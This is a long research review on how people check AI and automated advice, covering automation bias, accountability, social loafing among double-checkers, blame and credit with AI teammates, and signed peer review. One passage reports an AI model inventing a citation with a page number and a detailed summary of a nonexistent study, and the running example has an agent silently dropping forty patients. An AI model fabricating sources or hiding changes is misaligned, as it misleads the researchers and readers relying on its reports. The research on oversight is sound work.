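If an experiment counts only the AI errors that people miss, people who distrust all of the AI's advice can appear to have good judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode its advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. They rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and about 39 percent of the incorrect advice, so they could tell the two apart, but not well.

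Suppose a biologist treated the numbers in her agent's report in the same way, and 95 out of 100 were correct. She would reject about 26 correct numbers and catch two of the five wrong ones. Making her more suspicious would mostly lead her to reject more correct numbers. But a scientist who doubts a number can check the raw data before rejecting it, and if the agent was right, she has lost only some time. Suspicion therefore does less harm in research than in these experiments, as long as the scientist has the resources for a check that would settle the matter.

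Accountability could also discourage people from overriding the machine. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe ethicists' concern that officials will rely too much on an algorithm because they fear punishment for departing from it. An official who overrules a good recommendation can't blame the algorithm, as one who follows a bad recommendation can. The effect depends on which decisions people expect to have to explain. If a supervisor asks for reasons only when an employee disagrees with the AI, the employee can most easily avoid questions by agreeing with it.

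### What separated the successes from the failures

Timing does not explain the difference, because the students, the recruiters and the hospital players all knew before making any decisions that they would have to answer for them. Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to help when people know this in advance.

Expertise does not explain the difference either, since students improved in the simulator but the students who played recruiters did not measurably improve. Expertise does have some useful effect of its own. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on a tutoring task. The tutors still went wrong on about 66 percent of the questions that the AI had labelled wrongly, compared with about 76 percent for the online workers.

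The audience may matter more. The students answered to an experimenter who had a complete record of each gauge's readings, while the recruiters knew only that they would "answer questions", which could have meant filling in a form. People at work often know who might challenge them. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that participants described checking AI output when someone outside the business was likely to dispute it. One sales and marketing lead looked for references to defend the output even when it seemed "quite correct". These habits are self-reported, and looking for references that support a claim is a poor way to find out that it is false.

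The studies also differed in how much guidance people had about where to look. The students knew which instruments to trust and could check them at a glance. The recruiters' legal notice told them to verify the dashboard's assessment without explaining how it might go wrong. The warning that did increase checking explained that the AI had extracted information from the applications and compared it with the job requirements, which suggested what to compare. The people diagnosing block creatures had nothing independent to consult.

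Accountability may therefore work best when people know what to check and can check it quickly. The pilots don't fit this pattern, because they had just heard about five other signs of an engine fire, all available in the cockpit. Either these conditions are not enough, or the pilots already felt so accountable that the experiment could do little to increase that feeling. The experiments are too few and differ too much to decide between these explanations.

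More direct tests are coming. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describe an experiment in which some people know in advance that they will have to account for decisions made with an algorithm's advice. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial due to run until December 2027, varies people's accountability for an AI's errors while they forecast demand for a product. It separately varies their trust in the AI, which should help show whether accountability changes behaviour by lowering that trust or in some other way.

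In the meantime, a statistician who wants the biologist to check her agent's work should probably ask her how many patients the raw and cleaned tables each contain, rather than remind her that she is responsible for the paper. She then has a reason to look and knows where to look. But if she knows all the questions in advance, she may check only those points, so the statistician should withhold a few.

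## Two people monitoring one automated system

Many safety-critical workplaces have two people check important work. Two radiologists read the same mammogram and two nurses calculate the same dose, because people expect the second checker to catch what the first one misses. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) gives the example of an inspector who finds 70 percent of faulty components. A colleague of equal skill who works completely independently would find 70 percent of those the first inspector missed, so together they would find 91 percent.

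There is little evidence that two people monitor an automated system better than one. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative studies outside healthcare and found only nine, from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology laboratories. They concluded that two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

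### Social loafing

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. People in a group clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope, and they also put less effort into mental work. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of 75 percent as many uses for an object as they did alone. When watching a screen for brief flashes, they made more than twice as many errors.

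According to Cymek, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner is good at the task, and when their own work duplicates the partner's. All three conditions are likely when two competent people check the same output. One careful person may be enough to verify it, so each can reasonably think their own effort will add little.

But working with others can also make people work harder. They may want to outdo a colleague or make up for a weak one, and they often do better at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present. So it takes experiments to find out whether a second checker helps.

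### Pilots and co-pilots in the flight simulator

Skitka's report to NASA describes one such experiment, with 144 students. Forty-eight flew the simulator alone and the other 96 flew in pairs. The automated monitor again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, this time over four flights. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for monitoring.

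The students also received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group learned that they had to. The third group also had to verify every instruction, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of all the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

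Crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average. Neither a co-pilot, nor the training, nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference to this. The co-pilot and the prompt made no significant difference to commission errors either, but the training did:

| What students learned in training | Wrong instructions obeyed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify the monitor's instructions | 3.84 |
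| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, and how the two types of error arise | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the two types of error obeyed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. The order to verify did not help significantly by itself. The experiment with recruiters also weakly favoured a warning about errors over a reminder of responsibility. Even the best-trained crews obeyed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

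The experiment was large enough to rule out the full benefit expected if two people miss events independently. If one person misses 1.85 events out of six, two such people should both miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a gain that large, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

It is less clear why the co-pilots helped so little. They had sums to do, and they had to tell the pilot about a problem before anyone could press a button. Skitka did not record where the co-pilots looked, so the results can't show whether they were loafing.

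Another study in the same report suggests that a second person should have helped. Skitka told 70 students how reliable an aircraft's computer and its gauges were, then asked them which of two engines they would shut down when the computer and gauges disagreed. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka infers that people in the simulator obeyed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges. The students' decisions were hypothetical, and they had the reliability figures in front of them, but if Skitka is right, the co-pilots mostly didn't check the gauges either, or didn't speak up.

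### Sharing the monitoring of a chemical plant

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) at the Technical University of Berlin had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants used mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and monitored a program that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. They could check a diagnosis, such as a temperature being too high, by clicking to see the raw readings, and the researchers recorded each check directly. A full check took two clicks, and a diagnosis disappeared after five seconds if nobody started to check it.

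Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others shared only the monitoring task with a partner at the next desk. Partners couldn't see each other's screens, and they knew that only the team's performance would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Each pair together checked 125, counting any diagnosis that either partner checked, but this was not significantly more than people working alone. Over the 48 minutes, people working alone checked slightly more as they went on and people with a partner slightly less, so the pairs lost most of their early lead. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, so asking co-workers whether they feel responsible may be a poor way to find out that they are checking less.

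The same group also tested individual feedback as a remedy. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reported an experiment with 46 people, in which participants who expected feedback on their own monitoring loafed less. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) examined this more fully in two experiments. Some of the people who shared the monitoring learned that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance, while the others expected individual feedback after the experiment.

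People evaluated only as a team made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer of the automation's failures. Two of them together found no more failures than one person working alone. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so their teams benefited from having a second member.

This is good evidence that people check more when someone will look at their individual record. The feedback was a mild form of accountability, since participants did not expect to have to justify their actions. But it only brought them back to the level of people working alone. It offset the effect of sharing the task, with no sign that it reduced the automation bias people show by themselves.

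### How much two checkers should gain

Suppose that one person working alone detects a share *d* of failures. Two independent checkers both miss a failure with probability (1 − *d*)², so together they detect 1 − (1 − *d*)². If loafing reduces each person's share by a quarter, to 0.75*d*, the pair detects

1 − (1 − 0.75*d*)² = 1.5*d* − 0.5625*d*².

This is greater than *d* as long as *d* is below 0.5/0.5625, or about 0.89.

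| One person alone | Two independent checkers, no loafing | Two independent checkers, each a quarter worse |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 51% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

So a 25 percent loss per person can by itself cancel the benefit of a second checker only if one person alone already finds about nine failures in ten. If people find fewer than that and pairs still gain nothing, the partners must be missing the same failures more often than chance would predict. For example, suppose one person alone finds 60 percent of failures and each member of a pair finds 45 percent. By chance, both members would miss about 30 percent of failures. For the pair to do no better than one person, both would have to miss the same 40 percent.

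That might happen for several reasons. Some failures are harder to spot than others, whoever is looking. Both partners may be busy with the coolant at the same moment, or both may relax after the program has been right for half an hour.

The 2016 experiment provides real rates to compare with the formula, although it counted checks, not detected failures, because its program never made a mistake. People working alone checked 78 percent of the diagnoses and people with a partner checked 59 percent, almost exactly three quarters as many. The formula predicts that pairs would check 83 percent between them, but they checked 87 percent, so the partners were not neglecting the same diagnoses. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. But their pairs checked 11 percent more diagnoses than individuals did, and 36 participants were too few to tell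 whether a gain of that size was real.

The 2018 result has three possible explanations. People working alone may have found nearly all the failures, partners may have missed the same failures, or the pairs may have gained too little for the experiments to detect. The first explanation would matter least for research, because the people who checked figures from company reports found far fewer than nine in ten errors.

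### Whether the second checker sees the first one's verdict

Two people who check the same work often do so one after the other. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey studied this arrangement in two experiments published in 2022. Participants again ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check the quality of its products, either alone or as one of two successive checkers.

Cymek later reported that in one experiment, where the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, neither checker loafed. In the other, the second checkers saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, and they checked substantially less than people working alone. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), which went on to test a robot as the first checker, adds that these second checkers checked less often as time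 passed and missed more defects. The first checkers did not loaf, probably because they knew that somebody would see their work.

Yet pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments, even the one with loafing, so a second checker who loafs can still be better than none. This result and the gain among people who expected individual feedback make the 2023 review's conclusion look too pessimistic.

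Cymek also describes a 1997 experiment that is closer to reading a colleague's manuscript. Participants looked for errors in a document that somebody else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable.

Loafing may also depend on how busy people are. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, participants had only one thing to do. They searched 320 blurred pictures resembling mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in one picture out of ten, and used the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. When the checks were blind, people working alone found 40 percent of the letters and pairs found 71 percent. Two people who each found 40 percent independently would find about 64 percent. (Cymek gives 65, which doesn't match the formula in the paper.)

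The pairs did better than that because their members found slightly more letters than the people working alone. The first checkers found 50 percent and the second found 46, though neither figure differs significantly from the 40 percent found by people working alone. Two independent people with those rates would together find 73 percent, close to what the pairs achieved. The method partly produced this near-independence, because the partners' computers were not connected and Cymek combined the results of people who only believed they were working together.

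In the second experiment, the second checkers saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. The marks showed every letter E for three quarters of the session, then stopped. The second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each picture, significantly less than the first checkers' 8.9 but not significantly less than the 7.6 of people working alone. After the marks stopped, pairs found 67 percent of the letters, compared with 36 percent for people working alone. So seeing a partner's verdicts did little harm when people had no other work. It did more harm in the chemical plant, where people had two other tasks, a situation closer to most scientists' working days.

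In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Pairs whose members checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse them, as in the experiment with figures from company reports.

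### A paper with ten authors

Suppose the biologist's paper on the drug trial has ten authors. She sends the other nine her AI agent's page of results, with a note saying the analysis looks good. The statistician assumes she has run the code, and she assumes he has checked the choice of test. The other eight, most of them doctors, assume the two of them have checked the numbers.

Co-authors checking an AI-assisted paper face most of the conditions that encouraged loafing in the Berlin study. They are busy, their checks would duplicate one another, and they have already seen capable partners approve the work. Readers will judge the paper as a whole, much as if only the team were being evaluated. Rules that make every co-author liable for the whole paper give each of them more to lose, but don't make it easier to see who checked what. Co-authors are worse off than the study's participants in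 one respect, because the participants knew that monitoring was part of their job.

A long list of authors does not make up for this. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities. If each additional person reduces individual reliability by about 15 percent, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The same can happen with authors. If each of the ten independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing that forty patients are missing, there is only a 40 percent chance that at least one will notice. A single colleague who compared the patient counts would almost certainly find the problem.

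The ten are not independent either, because they are all reading the same summary. If the agent left out the forty patients, nobody can discover them by reading it more carefully. Someone has to open a different source. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a consultancy's article about this subject, contained a reference that an AI model had invented, with a page number. The model had also supplied a detailed summary of the study's methods and results. A reader exposed the error by trying to find the paper and failing.

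The biologist could instead assign each check to one colleague and ask for a report of the findings. One might compare the patient counts, another read the trial protocol and a third open the cited papers. Each would have a task that nobody else was doing and a result that the others could see, both of which reduce loafing. But nobody would catch an error that one of the three missed. For the few errors that could reverse the paper's conclusion, she could have two colleagues do the same check separately, without telling either what she, the agent or the other colleague had found.

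## People who share work and blame with a machine

The AI agent did the analysis, so the biologist has a partner even before she sends anything to her co-authors. People sometimes check less when a capable colleague shares the job, and they might do the same with a capable machine. Researchers have looked for this effect by asking people how responsible they feel, asking how hard they tried, and counting the errors they find. These measures often give different results, so one can't be substituted for another.

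### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In the experiment behind *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The students uncovered the blurred pictures with the mouse, as in Cymek's search for the letter E, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student saw and how long the student took. One group worked alone. The other worked as second inspectors after an industrial robot arm, and saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. The researchers had prepared these marks in advance, and the robot inspected nothing.

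The robot's marks covered every defect for the first three quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter. Students paired with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90 percent of each picture and spent about the same time on it. Both also reported putting in a lot of effort, doing a very good job and feeling responsible for the task, with no significant difference in their ratings.

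The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the information that would have exposed an automated assistant's error, missed the error, and had no idea afterwards what the information had been. If the same happens in a laboratory, a record that the biologist had the raw data open for ten minutes is poor evidence that she checked it.

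The result is less secure than it looks because the reported p value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.06. The statistical comparisons of search behaviour also left out the last quarter, when the robot missed things, although the averages stayed close in that quarter too.

People easily miss things they have stopped expecting, which could explain the result even if sharing the work had no effect. The robot's partners had only five unmarked defects to find, all near the end, while students working alone had 96. A student working alone on boards with five defects might have done just as badly. Under either explanation, the biologist would probably miss her agent's mistakes, since they are rare and she has little practice at finding them.

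The experiment had no group with a human partner, so it can't show whether a robot has more or less effect than a colleague. A 2020 study that the researchers describe compared people filling gift bags with cotton balls while working alone, with another person or with a robot. People tended to report the least effort with the robot, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes, which is the reverse of the circuit-board result. In *When robots reshape teams*, search-and-rescue teams with a robot member found as many victims as all-human teams, and their mental workload was no lower.

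Perhaps how the work is shared matters more than whether the partner is a person or a machine. Every bag a person filled added to the total, whereas a second look at an inspected circuit board usually adds nothing. People working with other people loaf most when their work duplicates their partner's, and checking an AI agent's analysis almost always duplicates work.

### How much of the decision is the person's own

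People may also feel less responsible beside a good machine because they really do contribute less. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured what they call causal responsibility, a person's own share in determining what happens. It is separate from responsibility as a duty. If X is the person's choice and Y is the aid's recommendation, the share is

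H(X | Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. H(X | Y) is how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows the aid's recommendations. A person who always obeys the aid scores 0, and a person whose choices are unrelated to its recommendations scores 1.

Sixty students played quality inspectors who had to tell intact items from defective ones by the height of a rectangle. Half did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. Each student worked with a weak aid, which was right 69 percent of the time, and a strong aid, which was right 87 percent.

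| Task and aid | Share that would have earned the best score | Actual share | Self-rated contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students contributed less when they had the better aid, and they were aware of this. But those with the hard task and the better aid still kept far too much of the decision, and would have done better to follow every recommendation. In a second experiment with 30 students, the share was similar, at 43 percent. Relying too little on the aid is the opposite of automation bias, and this result shows that people can feel they contribute little without deferring too much.

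The ratings came from asking students how far they had relied on the aid, so we can't tell from them whether anybody felt less of a duty to get the answer right. The students also could consult only the rectangle. When the biologist doubts her agent, she can open the raw data, and her share in the result depends on whether she does.

Other people may apply a harsher standard. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and an operator then flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors reports that a full container is empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels, while checking one that really is empty costs about 750 in lost production. Because 99.975 percent of the alerts are correct, the operator does best to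 obey them all, even those he doubts, and his causal responsibility under the formula is zero.

Five people at the factory judged an imaginary operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator said the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. A shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker thought he had acted wrongly and blamed him for the loss. Five opinions can't establish a general pattern, but the supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called the colleague who had recently filled the container.

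Whether the operator should have called depends on what a call costs. From the factory's figures, the expected loss from obeying an alert is 0.00025 × 5,040, or about 1.3 shekels, so calling about every alert makes sense only if a call costs less than that. Once he doubts an alert, the chance that it is false rises to about 0.22 percent, and a call is worth up to 11 shekels. It would be unfair to blame him for skipping a 15-minute walk, but it might be fair to blame him for skipping a quick call if he had a reason for doubt. By the same reasoning, the biologist should always compare her patient counts, since that takes seconds. A false result about a drug could also justify much longer checks than a tank of milk does.

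### Who takes the blame after a mistake

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested whether people use an AI teammate as an excuse. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't indicate which member had caused it. Half the participants read that the human's teammate was an AI system, and half that it was another employee. They then divided responsibility between the two teammates on sliders from 0 to 100.

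| Study and mistake | The human being judged | Points to that human, AI teammate | Points to that human, human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people): discrimination | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people): falsified finances | An employee | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people): loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
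| 4 (601 people): discrimination | Someone called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: discrimination | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. (The paper's text gives 64.6 for the falsified finances, but its summary table gives 65.6, which would make the largest difference 13.) They did this even when they were the human, though people usually protect themselves and the story gave them no reason to think they had done anything wrong.

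Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, whereas a human employee can question or override a result. Participants in the second study also rated how autonomous each teammate was, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's share. A feeling of threatened self-worth did not account for the effect in the third study, nor did ratings of the teammate's mental abilities in the fourth. But participants rated autonomy on similar sliders right after assigning responsibility, so they may have made one answer fit the other. Varying the AI's autonomy and measuring whether the blame changed would be a stronger test.

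Some other work supports the explanation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI in its stories, and people still blamed the human more, by 87 points to 57 in one version and 94 to 25 in another. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants held a human legal reviewer less responsible as the AI's role grew. This may not contradict the first result, because the stories also changed how much authority the reviewer had and how easily she could intervene. People may blame whoever seemed free to decide otherwise.

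But people don't always make that allowance. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blamed drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. People also hold the machine partly responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants gave an AI assistant a share of responsibility even though most of them described it as a tool. In the first bank study, people with an AI teammate still left it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

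The bank studies have several limits. All the mistakes were imaginary and concerned loans. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and they recorded only how people assigned responsibility after harm. Participants had nothing to check. The sliders also measured shares of responsibility rather than amounts, so a person who felt much less responsible than usual would still claim 56 points out of 100 if she thought the AI was slightly less responsible than she was.

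An AI system may not be available to share the blame in court or in a journal. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors allocate fault, and many of them blamed an AI system. When the researchers removed it from the list of those who could be at fault, the blame often moved to the person who had used it or to the victim. Readers of a faulty paper are in a similar position to the jurors who couldn't blame the AI, because journals hold only human authors responsible. In their own statement on AI use, the jury researchers write that "at least one human member of our research team" assumed full responsibility for whatever the AI systems helped to produce, without saying which member.

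### Less credit for good work

Expecting blame might encourage people to check, but they also care about credit. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand from information on the internet, used a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or used one trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post turned out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

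| Change compared with writing by hand | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* |
| Credit, personalised model | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences. A programming error spoiled the handwritten condition in Singapore, but people there also gave Robin more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar gain in credit for artists in two British studies.

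So using an ordinary AI model reduced Robin's credit everywhere the comparison was possible, but did not reduce the blame anywhere. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes users of AI as "losing on both sides", because they take full responsibility but share the credit.

The survey dates from 2023, when writing with AI was much less common. Robin barely looked at the post in any version, so the survey doesn't show how people would judge an author who used AI and then checked the result carefully. If careful checking restored the credit, as personalisation did, authors would have a reason to check and to describe their checks. Otherwise, the extra work would only lower their risk of blame.

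Researchers might also conceal that they used AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites earlier findings that people regard AI users as less competent and less motivated. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it. Their worry was justified, because participants acting as evaluators sometimes ranked a worker who relied less on AI above one who was 10 percentage points more accurate. A biologist who fears such a judgement may not tell a statistician about her AI agent, and the statistician then can't ask how she checked its work.

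### Feeling that the text is one's own

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, reports that people who use language models feel less responsible for the ideas they generate. Most experiments instead measure psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine".

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, a business proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. Each suggestion was at most one sentence long and appeared only when the writer asked for it. On a seven-point scale, felt ownership was 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Writers also reported less mental effort and made fewer edits, and roughly 30 percent of their final text came from the AI.

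These differences may not all come from the AI, because each kind of help was paired with a different kind of text. People may feel less attached to a business proposal for an invented scenario than to an email, whoever drafts it. Zhang and colleagues also averaged responsibility with three other ratings, personal ownership and two kinds of connection to the text, to get their ownership score.

For half the participants, the software imitated a sample of the person's own writing. These writers felt about 0.4 points more ownership, but they also accepted more of the AI's text and did not edit significantly more. If an AI agent wrote up results in the biologist's style, the paper might likewise feel more like hers without her examining it any more closely.

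People also seem to feel more ownership when they do more work before the AI starts writing. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer instructions felt that the resulting stories were more their own. But writing detailed instructions doesn't replace checking the AI's output.

People also put their names to text they don't feel they wrote. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), based on two studies with 30 and 96 people, found that users did not consider themselves authors of AI-generated text but refrained from publicly naming the AI as its author. An author's name on a paper is therefore weak evidence that the author feels the work is theirs.

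An author may not notice some of the AI's influence. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research suggesting that AI has little effect on people's overall goals but more on small decisions, which they don't always recognise. The agent's decision to drop forty patients is one example. The paper adds that even a complete record of who contributed what would not settle who is responsible. The biologist may accept that she is responsible and still not know that the decision was made.

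### Accepting blame without having checked

Only a few studies connect people's views about responsibility with the errors they make. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants got advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be wrong half the time. Those who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to drop a correct answer for its wrong one, but not significantly more likely to drop a wrong answer for its correct one.

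Matschak and colleagues think people who hold the AI responsible feel less need to justify their answers and so examine its advice less. But participants answered the questions about responsibility only after judging all the cars, so following the AI may have led them to call it responsible. The same doubt applies to the flight-simulator students' answers about off-loading responsibility.

A strong sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee good checking either, since the students who worked with the robot said they felt responsible and still found fewer defects. This helps reconcile the circuit-board result with the bank studies. The circuit-board study measured attention during the work, when the robot had been right for an hour and nothing suggested that it would fail. In the bank studies, participants gave a verdict after they knew that a mistake had happened. The biologist could scroll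 through the raw data without noticing the missing patients, submit the paper, and a year later sincerely tell a journal that the error was her fault.

She might even foresee this and still not check. Suppose one in fifty of her agent's analyses contains a serious error, and other people discover one in five of those errors. She would then face blame for one analysis in 250. If a full check takes two days, she would spend 500 working days to avoid being blamed once. Accepting a larger share of the blame hardly changes that calculation. A statistician who asks about the patient counts before every submission changes it much more, because the biologist then expects a question every time.

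## Signed peer reviews and signed audits

Few laboratories have a statistician who questions every analysis, but every paper carries its authors' names. If a name alone makes people expect questions, as the third step of the argument for named responsibility assumes, the biologist already has a reason to check her agent's work. This is hard to test on authors, because no journal will publish half its papers without names. It is easier to test on people who check others' work. Journal peer reviewers are usually anonymous to authors, but a few journals have chosen some reviewers at random and made them sign their reviews. Several countries have also changed their rules so that the public can find out who led each audit of a company's accounts.

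### Reviewers who signed

In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) found two reviewers for each of 125 consecutive papers submitted to the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They asked one reviewer, chosen at random, to let the paper's authors know their name, and kept the other anonymous. Two editors who did not know which reviewer had agreed to sign scored both reviews from 1 to 5 on seven points, including how well the review dealt with the paper's methods, whether it gave evidence for its comments and how constructive it was.

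The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.4 points would matter to an editor. Signed reviews scored 0.03 points better, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 points worse to 0.19 points better. The trial was therefore large enough to rule out a benefit of 0.4 points.

Two later trials used much the same scale:

| Trial | What the first group expected | Quality, first group | Quality, comparison group | Extra time, first group |
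|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ*, 1999 | Authors would learn their names | 3.09 | 3.06 | No significant difference |
| *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | Authors would learn their names | 3.35 | 3.14 | 24 minutes |
| *BMJ*, 2010 | Their signed reviews might appear online | 3.40 | 3.36 | 25 minutes |

Signed reviews were significantly better in quality only in the psychiatry journal's trial, and the gain was about half of what the journal's editors would have considered important. The journal randomised 408 reviews over 18 months, and two trainee editors scored the 358 that came back. Signed reviews were more polite, at 4.51 against 4.27 on a five-point scale, though both scores show that rudeness was rare. The gain in quality is a little less certain than its p value of 0.02 suggests, because only 135 people wrote the reviews but the analysis treated each review as independent.

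*BMJ* reviewers already signed their reviews for authors. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) tested whether a larger audience would affect the reviews. They told the reviewers of 225 papers that anyone might be able to read their signed reports, and compared them with the reviewers of 246 other papers. The first group spent an average of 182 minutes on a review and the second 157, but the two groups' reviews were equally good.

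One result from this trial looks more favourable. Editors gave the first group's reviews significantly higher scores (3.50 against 3.21) among papers that the *BMJ* later accepted, the only ones whose reviews could go online. But scores from those papers' authors showed no such difference. Reviewers also could not know which papers the journal would accept, and there was no significant difference among the papers they had recommended for acceptance. With so many subgroups, the difference in editors' scores could easily be due to chance.

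Reviewers may have spent their extra 25 minutes looking up references or softening their sentences. Even if they checked the paper more carefully, the scale might not have shown it, since van Rooyen and colleagues admit that it cannot measure whether a reviewer's comments are correct. A constructive, well-organised report could score well even if it criticised a flaw that didn't exist and missed a real one.

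Fiona Godlee, one of the editors behind the 1999 trial, had already worked with two colleagues on a test that avoids this problem. They sent *BMJ* reviewers a paper with planted weaknesses and counted how many each reviewer noticed. The 221 people who replied noticed about two on average. Among reviewers who did not know who had written the paper, those asked to sign noticed 1.7 weaknesses and those who stayed anonymous noticed 2.1. Among reviewers who did know, the figures were 1.8 and 1.9. Signers noticed fewer weaknesses in both groups, but neither difference was significant. Of the trials, this one is the most relevant to the biologist because she needs to find errors, and a well-written report on her agent's work would not help her if she missed them.

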